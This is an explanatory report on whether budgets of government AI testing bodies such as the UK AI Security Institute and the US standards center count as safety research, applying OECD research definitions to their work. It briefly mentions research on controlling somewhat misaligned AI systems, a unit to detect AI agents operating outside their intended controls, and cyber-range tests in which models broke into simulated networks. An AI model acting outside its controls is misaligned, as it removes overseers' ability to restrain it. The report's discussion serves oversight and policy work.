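# Does government testing, evaluation and standards work on AI count as safety research spending?

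## What do government AI testing bodies do, and why is their place in research totals disputed?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States set up theirs in 2023, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides the UK, including France and Japan. One institute's budget may cover several kinds of work. Some staff run experiments that would count as research at a university. Others check a company's new model before its release, draft guidelines for testers, or brief ministers.

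That mixture makes it hard to total global spending on AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some analysts count an institute's whole budget, while others would exclude part or all of it as "regulatory overhead", the cost of running oversight rather than producing new knowledge.

### The British and American institutes

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with "frontier" referring to the most capable models of the day. On 26 October 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a more permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the science department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services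 and building up the country's AI capabilities.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains why the government set up the institute. AI companies were doing most of the testing of their own models, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, about weapons for example, that only governments hold. The institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It had three functions: evaluating models, driving basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and scientists. It would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

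In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025) told a Commons committee that the new name better fitted its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. AISI has since moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, but it still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. That weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days.

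The American institute started under President Biden inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presents it and its British and Singaporean counterparts as a way to gather information about AI's harms sooner, in answer to the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is that nobody knows what harm a new technology will do until it is already hard to change.

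In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), intended as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model. He added, "we’re not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In autumn 2026 the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for all AI, "super intelligence". The name may change again, because a bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would write the body into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced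 by House Science* (2026).

A technical employee's week at either place is likely to revolve around evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Staff devise the tasks, write the software that runs them on the model, and interpret the scores. Colleagues attack the model's safeguards, by hand or with automated tools, to see whether it will help with something it should refuse. Much of the rest of the work is writing and talking. In June 2026 alone, according to its own list of outputs, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, publicly released parts of its evaluation software, and issued a joint statement with Germany. It also advises ministers. By late November it was warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems,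 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

CAISSI's staff do similar work with more emphasis on foreign competition. The center's official tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessments of rival countries' systems and the state of the international race. The center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why.

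### Six kinds of work on one budget

Government AI testing bodies can spend their budgets on six activities, and people disagree about research totals mostly because they have different activities in mind.

Grants to outsiders are the easiest spending to recognise as research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is mobilising more than £15 million for outside teams to work on remedies for AI risks, which would be research whoever funded it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, however, regard AISI's technical staff as its most critical asset and advise it against becoming a research funder.

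AISI's own scientists also research how to make models safer. In their work on "control", for instance, they study how people can oversee and restrain a system that is somewhat misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably behave as its makers intend. If it succeeded, this work would give developers a method for making a system less dangerous.

Evaluation science is research into how to test models validly, as distinct from running existing tests. For example, NIST's report AI 800-3 argues, according to the agency's summary, that testers get statistically sounder results if they state which statistical model they are using to analyse the scores. If an AI model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, a tester can treat the 70 per cent as a fact about those hundred questions, or as an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. The estimate needs a wider margin of error,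 and a tester who does not say which reading applies may report a difference between two models that is only noise.

Pre-deployment testing examines a model's abilities and safeguards before the public can use it. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their release. The minister said the purpose was to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

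Standards development means drafting and agreeing on shared technical specifications, and includes any measurement research behind them. CAISSI's draft SP 2400-801, open for public comment until February 2027, covers how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out practices that they hope will later inform formal standards, but say they do not seek to impose requirements on developers.

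That leaves regulatory assurance, which means checking whether a product or company meets a rule or commitment. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act and evaluates general-purpose models for "systemic risk". CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing from a European think tank, lists the office alongside the British and American institutes but argues that it is not really one of them, because it alone has regulatory powers. AISI and CAISI have no such powers, though CAISI has come close to this kind of work through an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems when federal bodies buy them.

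The six activities are hard to separate in practice, because the same engineers may write a test, study its flaws and run it on the next unreleased model. AISI uses Inspect, its free evaluation software, for pre-release testing, and outside researchers and other national institutes use it too. Governments also don't always divide the money by activity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists a further £120 million for AISI in a single line that covers testing, research and technical standards.

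### What a spending total is for

People compile totals of safety spending for at least three purposes, and each purpose calls for a somewhat different sum.

One use of the institutes' budget figures is to compare countries. ABC News did this in November 2026 when it put CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CFG's briefing has a longer table that lists each institute's funding where available. Whole budgets are a fair measure of which governments can examine an advanced model at all, since doing so requires paying for testers and computing power. The same table would be misleading as a comparison of research effort, because the EU figure is start-up money for an office that enforces a law, and the Singaporean figure is a 2022 setup grant for a centre that the government only later made into its safety institute.

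Another purpose is to compare spending on safety with spending on capability, meaning work to make AI more powerful or more widely available. In the same Lords exchange of June 2026, the minister cited £1.6 billion for Britain's "sovereign" AI capabilities, covering investment in AI firms and a hardware plan. Someone who wants to know how seriously a government takes AI's dangers relative to its opportunities has good reason to count all of AISI's spending as safety, including routine checks. But a comparison of whether knowledge of how to make AI safe is keeping pace with knowledge of how to make it powerful should count only research, which excludes familiar tests on one side and hardware purchases on the other.

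Funders also use totals to find neglected work, but a single figure for the whole field cannot reveal specific gaps and may hide them. AISI's founders meant it to take up research that companies and universities were neglecting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think several such gaps remain, including ways to identify AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and trace what they do.

A correct spending total can mislead when it is used for the wrong purpose. Suppose an institute spends £100 million a year, with £80 million going to testing each new model and £20 million to methods for making models safer. A minister comparing national testing capacity needs the £80 million figure, and may well want the full £100 million. A charity deciding whether work on safer models is short of money needs the £20 million figure. If the charity finds "£100 million for AI safety research" in a table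 and takes it at face value, it will think this work receives five times as much money as it does.

### Three questions inside the dispute

Officials describe the institutes in ways that could support either side of the dispute. AISI calls itself a research organisation. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, the government replied that AISI is committed to "rigorous, scientific research" and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), instead began with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills, as the model of a state with the expertise to act, then praised AISI's scientists and engineers. In the United States,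 NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists research and development, testing and evaluation, and guidelines and standards as separate lines of work.

The argument for counting the institutes is that serious attempts to test advanced models produce knowledge that developers, governments and other scientists can use, because nobody yet has dependable methods for finding out what these models can do or whether their safeguards will hold. On this view, a total that left this work out would miss much of what governments spend on understanding the risks of AI.

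Those who call government AI testing regulatory overhead reply that inspectors in every industry check products as they reach the market, and must repeat the checks for each release whether or not anyone learns how to build a safer product. They argue that counting the cost as research overstates how much is spent on finding better safety methods.

Put this way, the two sides are partly talking about different things, and it helps to take the dispute apart into three questions.

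A testing body's work counts as research if it produces new knowledge, but not if it only applies a known procedure to a new object. Official statisticians have had to draw this line for decades in fields from medicine to mining, and the OECD's Frascati Manual, the international guide to what counts as research and development, has criteria for it.

Part of the dispute is whether the work is about safety. CAISI's assessments of the international AI race may require original methods, but their subject is who is ahead. It is harder to classify AISI's 2026 finding that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The finding measures a danger but doesn't by itself make any model safer.

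Whether work belongs in a total depends on what the total measures and what it already includes. An AISI grant to a university team funds safety research, but an analyst who adds AISI's whole budget to the spending universities report will count the grant twice. A procurement check that nobody would call research still belongs in a total of what a government spends on keeping AI safe.

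## Where do official definitions draw the line between research and routine testing?

Governments around the world count research by the rules in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that compiles comparative economic statistics, first agreed the rules with national experts in Frascati, Italy, in June 1963 and has revised them six times since.

The OECD's Frascati Manual defines research and experimental development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work" that aims to add to the stock of knowledge and to find new uses for what people already know. R&D includes basic research, which has no particular use in view, applied research, which has a practical aim, and experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge and adds to it to make or improve products and processes. The definition doesn't depend on how important the work is, so a routine check is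 not R&D even if it saves thousands of lives.

### The five criteria

To count as R&D, an activity must, at least in principle, be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

Work is novel if it aims at new findings. In business, the findings must be new to the industry, so the OECD excludes copying and reverse engineering, however much the copying firm learns. Repeating an earlier study can still qualify if it turns up discrepancies. The clearest examples are medical. Running a blood test for a check-up is not R&D, but running a dedicated series of blood tests on people who are trying a new drug is. The laboratory procedure could be identical in both cases, but the check-up is meant to answer a question about one patient, while the series is meant to answer a question about the drug that nobody has yet answered. Similarly, an autopsy to find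 the cause of a death is ordinary medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D.

Creative work must be based on original ideas, so routine changes to a product or process do not count. Developing new methods for a routine task can still be creative. Recording daily temperatures is a "standard procedure", but investigating new ways to measure temperature is R&D, as is developing new models for weather prediction. Processing data counts only as part of a project to develop new ways of processing data.

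Work is uncertain when nobody can fix its outcome, cost or duration precisely at the start. The OECD uses this criterion to decide which prototypes count as R&D. It includes a model built to test a technical concept, with a high risk of failure, but excludes pre-production units "used to obtain technical or legal certifications", presumably because the maker already expects them to work and only needs someone to confirm it. The passage covers what the manufacturer builds and does not mention the certifying body's own tests, which come under the separate exclusion for routine testing.

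Although research must be "uncertain", an unknown result is not enough to make a test research. The result of a routine blood test is also unknown beforehand, yet the OECD does not count such tests as research.

Systematic work follows a plan, has a budget and leaves records of the process and the outcome. A single employee can meet this standard if that person is a researcher. The criterion probably rarely helps separate research from routine testing, because any competent test laboratory plans its work and keeps records.

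Finally, researchers must record their results in a form that others could use or reproduce. Negative results qualify. Publication is not essential. The OECD accepts that firms will keep results secret and that governments sometimes restrict even basic research for national security. CAISSI's decision to stop publishing its research would therefore not by itself disqualify the work, as long as staff record their methods and findings for colleagues to build on.

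### Testing and standardisation

The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D "even if undertaken by R&D personnel". It also excludes routine compliance with public inspection and the enforcement of standards and regulations. Maintaining national measurement standards, calibrating instruments against them, and routinely analysing materials, products, soil or air don't count as R&D either.

One paragraph covers laboratories that public bodies and consumer organisations run mainly to test products and verify that they meet standards. It excludes their standard testing and benchmarking from R&D, but includes any time their staff spend "devising new or substantially improved testing methods". A laboratory's spending can therefore include both research and routine testing, even if its accounts show only one figure.

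In software, creating new encryption or security techniques is R&D, but applying standard methods of encryption, security verification or data-integrity testing is not. A software project counts as R&D only if it depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty.

In the manual's chapter on government research, the OECD lists technical testing, standardisation and "the development of new instrumentation" among the services that government units should leave out of R&D. The last item seems to conflict with the general rules, which include new methods of measuring temperature and treat tests of an improved radiation detector as experimental development. But the OECD also tells statisticians in the government chapter to follow the general rules when they identify R&D, so the five criteria should presumably prevail. The exclusion would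 then apply only to instruments that a government laboratory builds as a service to others, which is less strict than the list suggests when read alone.

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must test the drug on human volunteers, normally in three phases. The OECD lets statisticians treat all three phases as R&D "by convention", so that countries' figures are comparable. A fourth phase, after approval, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. Testing that the law requires before a sale can evidently be research. The convention stays close to the five criteria because the trials test whether a new drug works, and it means statisticians don't have to judge every trial. The OECD's guidance on software contains no comparable convention.

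### Policy advice, grants and overheads

Government bodies that employ scientists usually also have them do work other than research. The OECD excludes from R&D any work that closely supports policy, including policy advice, legal advice and media relations. Its description of policy-related studies also includes the continuing analysis and monitoring of outside events, such as defence and security analysis. Research that gives decision-makers a thorough knowledge of a social, economic or natural phenomenon counts as R&D if it meets the five criteria and normal academic standards.

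Many government evaluations fall between advice and research. To classify them, the OECD suggests looking at the expertise of the people involved, how the organisation records what it learns, and how it assures the quality of its questions and methods. The OECD sees a "significant risk" that officials or contractors will present socio-economic consultancy as R&D. Scientific advisers who apply established decision criteria are not doing research, though people who develop better methods for science-based decisions may be doing research.

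Raising, managing and distributing research grants is not R&D, because the institution that receives the money does the research. The OECD makes an exception for a government unit that does its own research and also pays others to do research. That unit may count the cost of preparing and monitoring the outside contracts as part of its own R&D spending, but employees who only administer the contracts do not count as research personnel.

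The OECD allows a performer's R&D spending to include overheads, such as laboratory heating and a share of the cost of cleaning, security, maintenance and central finance, even though these are not research activities. Every official research total therefore includes some spending on support services. These overheads have little to do with the "regulatory overhead" in the dispute about AI testing, because the cost of running an inspection service does not count as R&D.

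### Judging the institution or the project

Checking every project against five criteria takes a lot of work, so the OECD lets statisticians use an "institutional approach" "in selected cases" and judge the work by the kind of organisation that does it. Most projects at a research institute or research university can then qualify as R&D. Projects at businesses, or at institutions "not totally devoted to R&D", still need checking against the criteria.

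The two methods can give opposite answers about the same work. A hypothetical national food laboratory spends £10 million a year developing new ways to detect contaminants and £30 million running established tests on imported food. If the statistical office accepts the laboratory as a research institute and doesn't check its individual projects, reported R&D could approach £40 million. Checking each project would reduce the figure to £10 million, because the import tests would count as routine work.

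The manual as a whole supports the £10 million answer. Even when an institution's main activity is R&D, the OECD counts its testing and quality control only if they mainly serve that R&D. Where the main purpose is a related scientific activity, statisticians should separate out the research and count only that. Both rules exclude the import tests. The institutional approach inflates the figure only when a statistical office relies on the institution's classification without separating out its secondary work.

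On a strict reading, the projects of a body like AISI need to be checked individually. AISI calls itself a research organisation, which makes it tempting to apply the institutional approach by mistake. But it also advises ministers and tests companies' unreleased models, and an institution with these duties is hard to describe as "totally devoted to R&D".

Such checks will still leave some disagreement. The OECD admits that the criteria are "particularly difficult to apply" in testing and standardisation, among other fields, and that differences in how these fields are treated have important effects on international comparisons.

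### The American budget rule

American agencies follow Circular A-11, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions for preparing the federal budget. The circular's definition of R&D, as it appears in *Definitions of Research and Development*, is almost word for word the Frascati one. That document comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that compiles the country's research figures.

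Under the circular, agencies must exclude routine product testing, quality control, the collection of general-purpose statistics, routine monitoring, and the evaluation of an operational programme unless the programme is itself R&D. They count the training of scientists as education. They include administrative expenses for R&D, including the running costs of research facilities and other overheads, but a routine test does not count as R&D merely because the same managers oversee it.

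Agencies have struggled to apply this distinction consistently. The National Science and Technology Council's *Federal R&D Reporting Model* (2016) sets out an interagency committee's guidance on the problem. One agency had asked whether "test and evaluation" belonged in R&D. The committee's rule of thumb is that testing counts as R&D while the agency is still developing a prototype. A project is still at the prototype stage if most experts expect the tests to lead designers to do significant further research. Once the work is no longer novel and has become routine product development, it no longer counts as R&D. Deciding when that happens takes "engineering judgment".

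The guidance also defines personnel costs more broadly than the OECD's general rule on grants suggests. These costs cover the salaries of federal employees who monitor or oversee research projects, including those that outside organisations carry out.

The US Geological Survey changed what it counted as R&D after reviewing its mapping and monitoring against Circular A-11 and the Frascati Manual. It concluded that routine work was not R&D but that developing new ways to map and monitor was. As a result, the research shares of several of its programmes changed in the 2016 budget request. The National Science and Technology Council found that the figures agencies gave to OMB differed from those they gave to the National Science Foundation's surveys, even on a comparable basis, although both requests used the same definition.

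According to the Council of Graduate Schools (2026), OMB has proposed applying the A-11 definitions more widely by requiring agencies to classify their research awards as basic research, applied research or experimental development.

### The 2016 redefinition

In July 2016 OMB narrowed what agencies could report as development. The Frascati Manual's new edition had stated more prominently that pre-production work, the non-experimental engineering that precedes full manufacture, was not experimental development. In line with this, OMB told agencies to exclude "operational systems development", a large defence category that pays for upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full production.

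The new definition of development cut reported federal R&D funding for the 2017 fiscal year by almost a fifth. NCSES's *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* (2021) puts the total at $125.3 billion under the new definition, against $155.0 billion under the old one, and states that the decline was "not the result of a change in R&D policy". NASA also stopped reporting about $2 billion of development work as R&D. The Department of Energy, the only other agency that might have had such spending, had never counted it as R&D.

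Funding rose about 1 per cent between 2016 and 2017, from $126.1 billion to $127.3 billion, when both years are measured on the new basis. The published figures, which include research facilities and equipment, appeared to show a fall from $150.4 billion to $127.3 billion because the 2016 figure was on the old basis. NCSES later recalculated the series back to 2000 on the new basis.

The defence contractors doing the work seem to have shared OMB's view, as interviews with them produced considerable evidence that they did not regard much of it as R&D. The Defense Department also stopped including management support for research and testing in its reports to OMB, an item worth $6.8 billion in the proposed 2020 budget. But NCSES still included it, because the OECD treats the cost of managing research as part of the cost of doing it.

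The episode is a precedent for taking money out of a research total without cutting any programme. It does not settle how to classify a testing body, since most of the money removed was for upgrading military systems. The way statisticians handled the change is perhaps more useful, because readers can see what difference the definition makes. They revised the figures for earlier years, and NCSES still reports the wider defence total separately in its March 2026 tables.

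### Canada's related scientific activities

Canada has a category, "related scientific activities", for scientific work that falls outside R&D. Statistics Canada listed it alongside R&D in its 2010 tables of federal spending on science and technology. The agency still collects spending and staffing figures from each department, most recently through *Federal Science Expenditures and Personnel 2026/2027*.

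The OECD uses a similar phrase, "related scientific and technological activities", for work that includes testing and standardisation. If the Canadian category has the same scope, the imaginary food laboratory would report £10 million as R&D and £30 million as related scientific activity. Its import tests would count towards national spending on science but not towards spending on R&D.

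## How do governments record these budgets?

The British government records AISI's budget as research and development (R&D). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute until July 2026, gave it £66 million from a £13.9 billion R&D budget for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. In *DSIT research and development (R&D) allocations for 2025/2026*, DSIT (2025) said the money was meant to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". DSIT lists AISI on a single line of the document's table and does not divide the money between research, testing and advice to ministers.

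A longer plan, *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (DSIT, 2025), followed in October 2025. It allotted AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. The department's total R&D budget was to grow faster than inflation over those four years, but AISI's allocation was flat in cash terms, so it would buy a little less each year.

A footnote states that AISI's money is for "planned activity to maintain current operations" but doesn't describe those operations. The phrase probably means only that the plan left no room for expansion, though it could also be read as an admission that AISI runs a service.

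DSIT did separate research from other work elsewhere in the same table. It noted that the line for the Office for Life Sciences, which supports medical research and the drug industry, covers only R&D and leaves out money for manufacturing. AISI's line has no such note. Either DSIT regarded everything AISI does as R&D, or it paid for the rest under another heading that the table doesn't show.

### Revised budgets and a missing year

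During 2025/26, DSIT revised AISI's budget for the year to £69 million, according to its *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum explaining the department's revised budget to Parliament. The following year's allocation of £60 million was 13 per cent lower. *DSIT Main Estimate memorandum 2026 to 2027* (DSIT, 2026) attributes the fall to the government's multi-year spending settlement.

Both memoranda present these figures as R&D "under the Frascati definition", so the department was claiming to follow the OECD's rules for what counts as R&D. But it supplied the tables as background, at the request of the Commons science committee, and warned that the figures were not firm spending commitments.

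The supplementary memorandum also records no R&D spending by AISI in 2024/25, on the grounds that the institute was "established at the start of 2025-26". The institute already existed before then. Kyle wrote to the Commons committee about renaming it in February 2025, when it had been testing models for more than a year, and DSIT itself called the £66 million "continued investment".

AISI probably became a separate line in the R&D accounts only in April 2025, and its earlier spending probably sat under another heading, perhaps the table's large entry for other DSIT programmes. A time series built from the memorandum will show British spending on AISI rising from nothing to £69 million in a year, but most of that rise would come from the change in bookkeeping.

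### Capital, running costs and actual spending

British departments have separate budgets for capital and for "resource" spending, the Treasury's term for day-to-day costs, including staff. Capital normally means assets that last beyond the current year, such as buildings and broadband networks, but the government also counts R&D as capital.

A capital budget for research can evidently pay for staff, including staff who do no research, so AISI's £60 million may cover salaries as well as computers. In the space agency's accounts, corporate staff were on the capital budget until April 2026, when DSIT absorbed the agency and moved their costs to its administration budget. DSIT's R&D tables don't split AISI's allocation between salaries, computing power, outside grants and overheads, so the "capital" label doesn't help separate research from routine work.

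The distinction may still matter to AISI's managers, because the 2025 spending review set capital budgets to 2029/30 but resource budgets only to 2028/29, which gave bodies funded as R&D an extra year of certainty. Ministers could also count AISI's £240 million towards their promise of £86 billion for public R&D over four years. That is a reason to be a little wary of the R&D label, though the sum is far too small for the promise to have depended on it.

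Parliament approves spending under headings much broader than AISI's budget, which it doesn't vote on separately. DSIT lists AI under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband and two regulators, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. The main research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), comes under "Science and Research". If AISI belongs with the rest of the department's AI work, as seems likely, it appears as R&D in one table of the same memorandum and alongside regulators in another.

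The department divides its results in a similar way. *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (DSIT, 2026) mentions the £240 million in a passage on R&D investment, under the aim of economic growth. It describes AISI's work under a different aim, "technology you can trust", alongside online safety and cyber security.

None of the figures so far is a record of what AISI spent. The annual report's chart of spending in 2025/26 has separate entries for UKRI, the space agency and a £10 million shared-services company, but not for AISI. Spending can differ from the budget. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, had an R&D budget of about £184 million that year, but the chart shows spending of £152 million. The two figures may not cover exactly the same items, but the gap is large enough that it would be unwise to treat AISI's £69 million as money spent.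 DSIT had warned that its R&D plans were a guide and might not match the final accounts, because it meant to move money between programmes and years.

### The extra £120 million

In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for AISI, covering testing, research and technical standards together. In the announcement's entry for AISI, the Treasury didn't state how many years the money must cover or describe it as R&D. It did list another item in the same package, on AI and jobs, as £10 million "per year".

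The government has not published a schedule for spending the £120 million, and the annual figure depends heavily on it. If the money is spread evenly over three years, it adds £40 million a year to the £60 million already planned. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, that year's budget reaches £180 million. Until the government publishes a schedule, it is safest to record the £120 million as a commitment without an annual value.

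Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported that the Chancellor's package also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. The unit is much closer to an emergency service than to a laboratory. Because it has its own budget, an analyst can leave it out of a research total without guessing at a share of AISI's money. The package also provided £165 million for biosecurity, including a new laboratory. Counting the whole package as "AI safety" would mix AISI's budget with disease surveillance and the defence of hospital computers.

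AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved with it, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. UKRI went to the renamed business department. Peers questioned the change, and a minister confirmed that UKRI's £9.22 billion research budget would continue, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported. When one peer asked for an assurance that AISI could keep up its momentum, the minister pointed to the new AI minister's seat at Cabinet.

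All the R&D tables that list AISI therefore come from a department that no longer exists. The Cabinet Office may keep the classification, since the OECD's definition doesn't depend on which minister is in charge. But AISI now sits alongside a policy taskforce and the Prime Minister's own staff, so a statistician who judged it by its surroundings would be much less inclined to call it a research body than a year earlier. A change in its recorded R&D after 2026 might reflect only this move.

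### The American appropriation

Congress funds CAISSI through NIST. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, it set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI "research and measurement science" and allowed up to $10 million of that for the center, then still called CAISI. The $10 million was a maximum, so Congress did not guarantee the center any particular sum.

The right figure depends on what the total is meant to include. The $55 million includes NIST's AI research outside the center, some of which may have little to do with severe risks. The $10 million covers the body most like AISI but leaves out any measurement research on safety by other NIST staff. Adding the two would count the $10 million twice, because it is already part of the $55 million.

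The heading, like Britain's, describes the work as research, but that doesn't establish that all of it meets the federal definition of R&D. NIST must still apply the White House budget rules, which exclude routine testing, when it reports its R&D spending. "Measurement science" could include both inventing a new way to test a model's safeguards and maintaining an existing test.

The administration asked to increase the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. The $11 million is slightly more than the $10 million Congress had named for 2026, so the two figures presumably don't cover quite the same costs. The House bill that would write the center into law would authorise $20 million a year. An authorisation permits Congress to provide money later, but the agency can't spend anything until Congress appropriates the funds. Neither the $28 million nor the $20 million belongs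 in a total of money spent, but both indicate how large a center the administration and the House committee want.

### Canada and Singapore

Canada's 2024 federal budget listed enforcement separately from a new AI safety institute. The institute was to receive C$50 million over five years, and a commissioner's office was to receive C$5.1 million to begin enforcing a proposed AI law, which Parliament never passed. An analyst can count the first sum and omit the second without estimating anything, but the budget doesn't show how much of the institute's money would go to research.

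In 2022 Singapore's government put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, to research technologies that make it safer to share and use data. The grant is good evidence of research spending because it went to a university for research, and the case for counting it as R&D is stronger than the case for counting AISI's funding. But the centre became Singapore's AI safety institute only in 2024, so the grant is rather weak evidence of spending on AI safety.

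### What the British R&D label covers

DSIT's treatment of other bodies suggests that it applied the Frascati definition loosely. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific questions, appears in the same table as AISI with about £18 million of R&D in 2025/26. DSIT attributed a rise in the office's R&D spending partly to "providing science insights to government and covid inquiry costs". The sums are small, but the cost of taking part in a public inquiry is plainly not research, and the Frascati Manual tells statisticians to exclude the kind of advisory work that DSIT counted as R&D.

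The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, is a closer parallel to AISI. For 2026/27 its capital budget is £136.6 million and its R&D figure is £131 million. The £5.6 million difference equals its "financial transactions", a category for loans and investments, so DSIT appears to have counted all the rest of the capital budget as R&D. The same subtraction produces the R&D figure for the Met Office, the national weather service.

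This suggests that DSIT classified money by the body and the type of budget, and did not examine each project. That is close to the OECD's institutional approach. The money may not pay for routine work, since customers' fees or other budgets could cover calibration and daily forecasts.

These documents don't list AISI's capital spending separately, so nobody can repeat the subtraction for it. The case for its label has to rest on what is known of its work. According to DSIT, the institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2026 and had tested over 30 advanced models. DSIT presented the tests as an achievement of what it called the world's leading government body for AI safety and security research, and seems to have seen no conflict between testing and research. Many of the tests may well have been research, particularly the early ones, for which staff had to invent the methods.

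The R&D label is therefore good evidence that the government meant AISI to produce scientific knowledge and funded it from money reserved for research, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the work would meet the OECD's five criteria. If AISI moved half its staff from inventing tests to repeating old ones, the table would still list its budget as £60 million. To find the research share, AISI would have to record how much time its staff spend on each kind of work.

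## Is testing a new AI model research or routine checking?

Testing a new AI model is partly research and partly routine checking, and the balance depends more on how new the test is than on the model. By the OECD's five criteria, staff are doing research when they invent a test and find out whether it works, but mostly not when they run a finished test on another model. A single evaluation at AISI can involve both.

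### One evaluation from start to finish

For many of its cyber evaluations, AISI uses a "cyber range", a simulated computer network. Staff give an AI agent a goal inside it, such as finding protected data, and leave it to work alone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the hardest so far has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it on every completed run without human help.

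Someone first had to decide that this danger was worth measuring. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute stopped relying on public "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The challenges were too simple and unrealistic for the risks AISI wanted to study, and they represented defenders' monitoring poorly. Time spent choosing what an experiment should measure is part of planning the experiment, so it would count as research here. Choosing a risk is not research in itself, since governments review threats all the time and the OECD excludes continuing security analysis from R&D.

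Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing the range, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence authority, reviewed the design.

This step meets all five criteria fairly easily. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, so the builders knew a solution existed. They did not know whether Zero Energy had one, which makes the work uncertain as well as novel. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterwards, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The design needed original ideas, the project followed a plan, and a technical report records the results for others. Some of the five months must have gone on ordinary system administration, but that work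 served the research and would count as part of it.

The testers then had to get the model to perform at its best, which specialists call elicitation. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Testers also choose which tools a model gets and how long it may work. In the April evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, according to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A low score can therefore reflect a low token limit rather than a weak model. Working out how many tokens and which tools a fair test requires is research, but giving each model the allowance already written in a protocol is not.

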